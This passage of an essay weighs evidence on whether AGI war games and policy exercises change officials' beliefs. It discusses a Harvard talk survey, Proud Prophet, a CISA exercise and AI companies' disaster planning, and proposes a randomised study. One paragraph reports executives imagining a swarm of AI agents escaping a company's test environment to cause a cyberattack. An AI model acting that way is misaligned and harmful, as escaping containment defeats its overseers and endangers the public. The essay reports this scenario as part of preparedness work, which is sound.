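The 20% of experts who moved down are only two people, so the last row is weak evidence. If the clearer pattern in the other rows also held for games, an exercise for officials who are new to AI would change more minds than one for specialists. Many players of Intelligence Rising already knew the field, so the average effect on them may have been small.

However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Participants who had just changed their minds may have decided that they couldn't have known much before, which would produce some of this pattern by itself.

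The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% range, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was 93% before the event and 96% after it. But people who agree on that priority may still want different policies, such as a pause or a faster American programme to stay ahead of China.

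Little else happened to these people in an hour, so something about the event probably changed their answers, though not necessarily the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about the danger may feel pressure to report more of it. Also, 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have skipped the second because they disliked the event.

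To show what caused the change, the organisers would have needed a randomly assigned comparison group that heard a different talk. A later survey would have shown whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares describe neither, and they were evaluating an event at which they were the speaker and the moderator.

A game might change people's views more than a talk does, because the players make the decisions themselves. It might also change them less, because nobody gets 13 uninterrupted minutes to make a case while three teams are bargaining over chips. We can't tell which from the Harvard survey.

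### Proud Prophet and American nuclear plans

Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983, is a well-known example of a game that supposedly changed policy. The players included the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey. Hardly any other game has had players who would have advised the president in a nuclear war.

In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the political scientist Paul Bracken describes a war game in which the American side used limited nuclear strikes, hoping the Soviet side would back down. The Soviet side struck back harder, and the game ended in a general war that killed about half a billion people in the first exchanges. Bracken argues that this discredited limited nuclear war and several other ideas then popular in Washington, and that officials talked about them less freely afterward.

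If he is right, this is a strong example of a game that made people act differently in office. But the argument relies heavily on the order of events, and the government has released only part of the record. Much else happened in the same few months. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In November a NATO exercise alarmed some people in Moscow. President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He had also disliked nuclear weapons long before the game.

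Limited nuclear strikes also remained an option in American war plans. The game may therefore have changed how officials spoke more than what they planned to do. A memo that changed a plan and cited the game as the reason would be much better evidence of its influence than the timing, unless the change was already coming.

The same problem affects AGI exercises. Jake Sullivan's classified exercises began in 2022, the year the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions had other supporters and other reasons, so the timing alone does not show that the exercises influenced them.

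### Exercises by governments and AI companies

Governments have used these exercises, including in Canada and Europe, but it is much harder to show that they changed a policy because of one. Girven says RAND's games can help agencies and their foreign counterparts test their assumptions and find blind spots. He gives no example of a policy that changed afterwards.

An American exercise in June 2024 is better documented, although it wasn't about AGI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA didn't disclose the scenario, but an official said it involved "threats we are seeing now".

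CISA drew on this exercise and a second one to write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. This is a documented but modest result, because CISA held the exercise partly to help write the playbook. The players may have improved the document without changing anyone's mind about whether to have one. Procedural effects like this are probably the most common, and the easiest to find in the records.

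AI companies have also started to act out disasters. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of the Axios report, the executives consider the most likely event to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The cause could be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a person who finds a new way to misuse an available model. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes this as planning for a runaway AI and leaves out the human attacker.

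The report doesn't describe roles, turns or adjudication, so some of this "gaming out" may be ordinary meetings. OpenAI confirmed its teams do "preparedness exercises" but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The executives are preparing for largely political consequences. They expect public anger and an attempt by Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, to shut AI down quickly. The planners think a shutdown would be difficult because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download powerful open-weight models. The work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* also reports that the companies don't expect new regulation to pass now, but want to influence the laws that politicians will consider after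 a disaster.

The organisers of the Ottawa workshop wanted governments to have agreements ready for such a moment. The companies are preparing for it with their own interests in mind. If the companies have draft laws and friendly contacts and governments have nothing ready, the companies' exercises could affect policy more than any RAND has run.

This still isn't evidence that the exercises changed what the executives believe. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. People who expect a disaster plan for it, so the belief may well have come before the exercises. Axios also doesn't connect the exercises with any decision to develop AI more slowly, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed real incidents.

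### Persuasion without evidence

The most serious worry about these exercises is that a vivid scenario can convince people without giving them any reason to be convinced. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this danger in 1982, when they asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the same break plus an invasion. Yet forecasters gave it an average estimate of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

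An AGI exercise takes players through a detailed story for several hours. If the story has five steps and each has a 60% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 8% chance of happening, but someone who has just played through all five steps may find it hard to see the story as unlikely.

Before the game starts, the slides for Intelligence Rising, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that they will experience dynamics and decisions "representative of the future of AI tech development". Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that it would be great to help the Trump administration realise that there has to be some coordination or cooperation on developing algorithms. He may be right, but running a game to lead officials to a conclusion is advocacy, and officials should treat the experience as they would a lobbyist's presentation.

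Organisers can reasonably reply that people's existing views often rest on very little evidence too. An official may assume that no company would release a system it thought unsafe, or that the great powers would agree on a treaty once the danger was obvious. She may never have said this aloud, but in a game she has to act on it. When the other teams refuse her treaty, she has to explain why she expected them to sign, and may find that she can't name any terms Beijing would accept. This is useful to know even if AI doesn't develop as it does in the game.

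A game can inform a player and frighten her in the same afternoon. The important difference is whether she leaves with a reason she can check. A player who realises that nobody in her ministry can assess an AI model can look at the staff list the next morning, but one who is simply more frightened because everyone died at the end has nothing to look up. Greater confidence doesn't show which of these happened. At Harvard, people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But people swept along by a good speaker would probably feel more confident too.

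The final safety roll in Intelligence Rising could be used to test whether a vivid ending changes players' views, because the number on the die contains no information about real AI. Two groups could face the same odds and play equally well but see opposite endings. If the players who saw the world end leave more afraid than those who saw it survive, the difference must come from the vividness of the ending. Organisers could start checking this in their ordinary sessions by recording the odds and asking players for their estimates before and after.

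### A randomised study

A larger study could separate what people learn in a game from what merely frightens them. Suppose an independent team recruits 600 officials and legislative staff, most of them new to AI, and puts them into 60 groups of ten. Chance decides what each group does:

- **Game.** Thirty groups play for three hours. On the last turn a company outside the players' control deploys RTAI, and a die gives it a 50% chance of being safe. About half of the groups therefore see a catastrophe.
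- **Briefing.** Fifteen groups spend three hours reading and discussing the same facts, arguments and options, without roles or an ending.
- **Waiting list.** Fifteen groups only answer the questions, and play after the study is over.

Everyone in the study answers the same questions a week before the session, the day after it and six months later. They estimate the chance that AGI arrives by a given year and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. They also decide whether to accept a treaty that would delay their own country's leading company by a year, because a question reveals a policy preference only if it involves a trade-off. Researchers who don't know who played measure conduct in office by counting the briefings, contingency plans and written proposals that each participant requests or produces over the next year.

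If the game and the briefing change people's views equally, the information was enough, and a briefing is much cheaper. If the game changes them more, but only in the groups that saw a catastrophe, the sceptics are right about vividness. The best result for the organisers would be that the game changes views more than the briefing does, by about the same amount after either ending, and that the change is still there six months later. The new views might still be mistaken, so participants could also forecast ten AI-related events due within the year, which would show whether playing had made their expectations more accurate.

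Sixty groups, with 15 per condition, should be enough to measure changes in views. If people's estimates of catastrophe typically differ from the average by about 25 points, are fairly stable over time and are influenced only a little by others in their group, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, which is roughly the average change at Harvard. RAND has already run more than 60 sessions. Persuading senior people to be randomly assigned to play or read would be harder than running enough sessions.

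What officials do in office is much harder to study. If 10% of officials would normally ask for a contingency plan within a year and the game raised this to 15%, the team would need nearly 700 people in each condition to detect the change as reliably. The whole study has only 600, so the team could detect a change only if the game's effect was very large.
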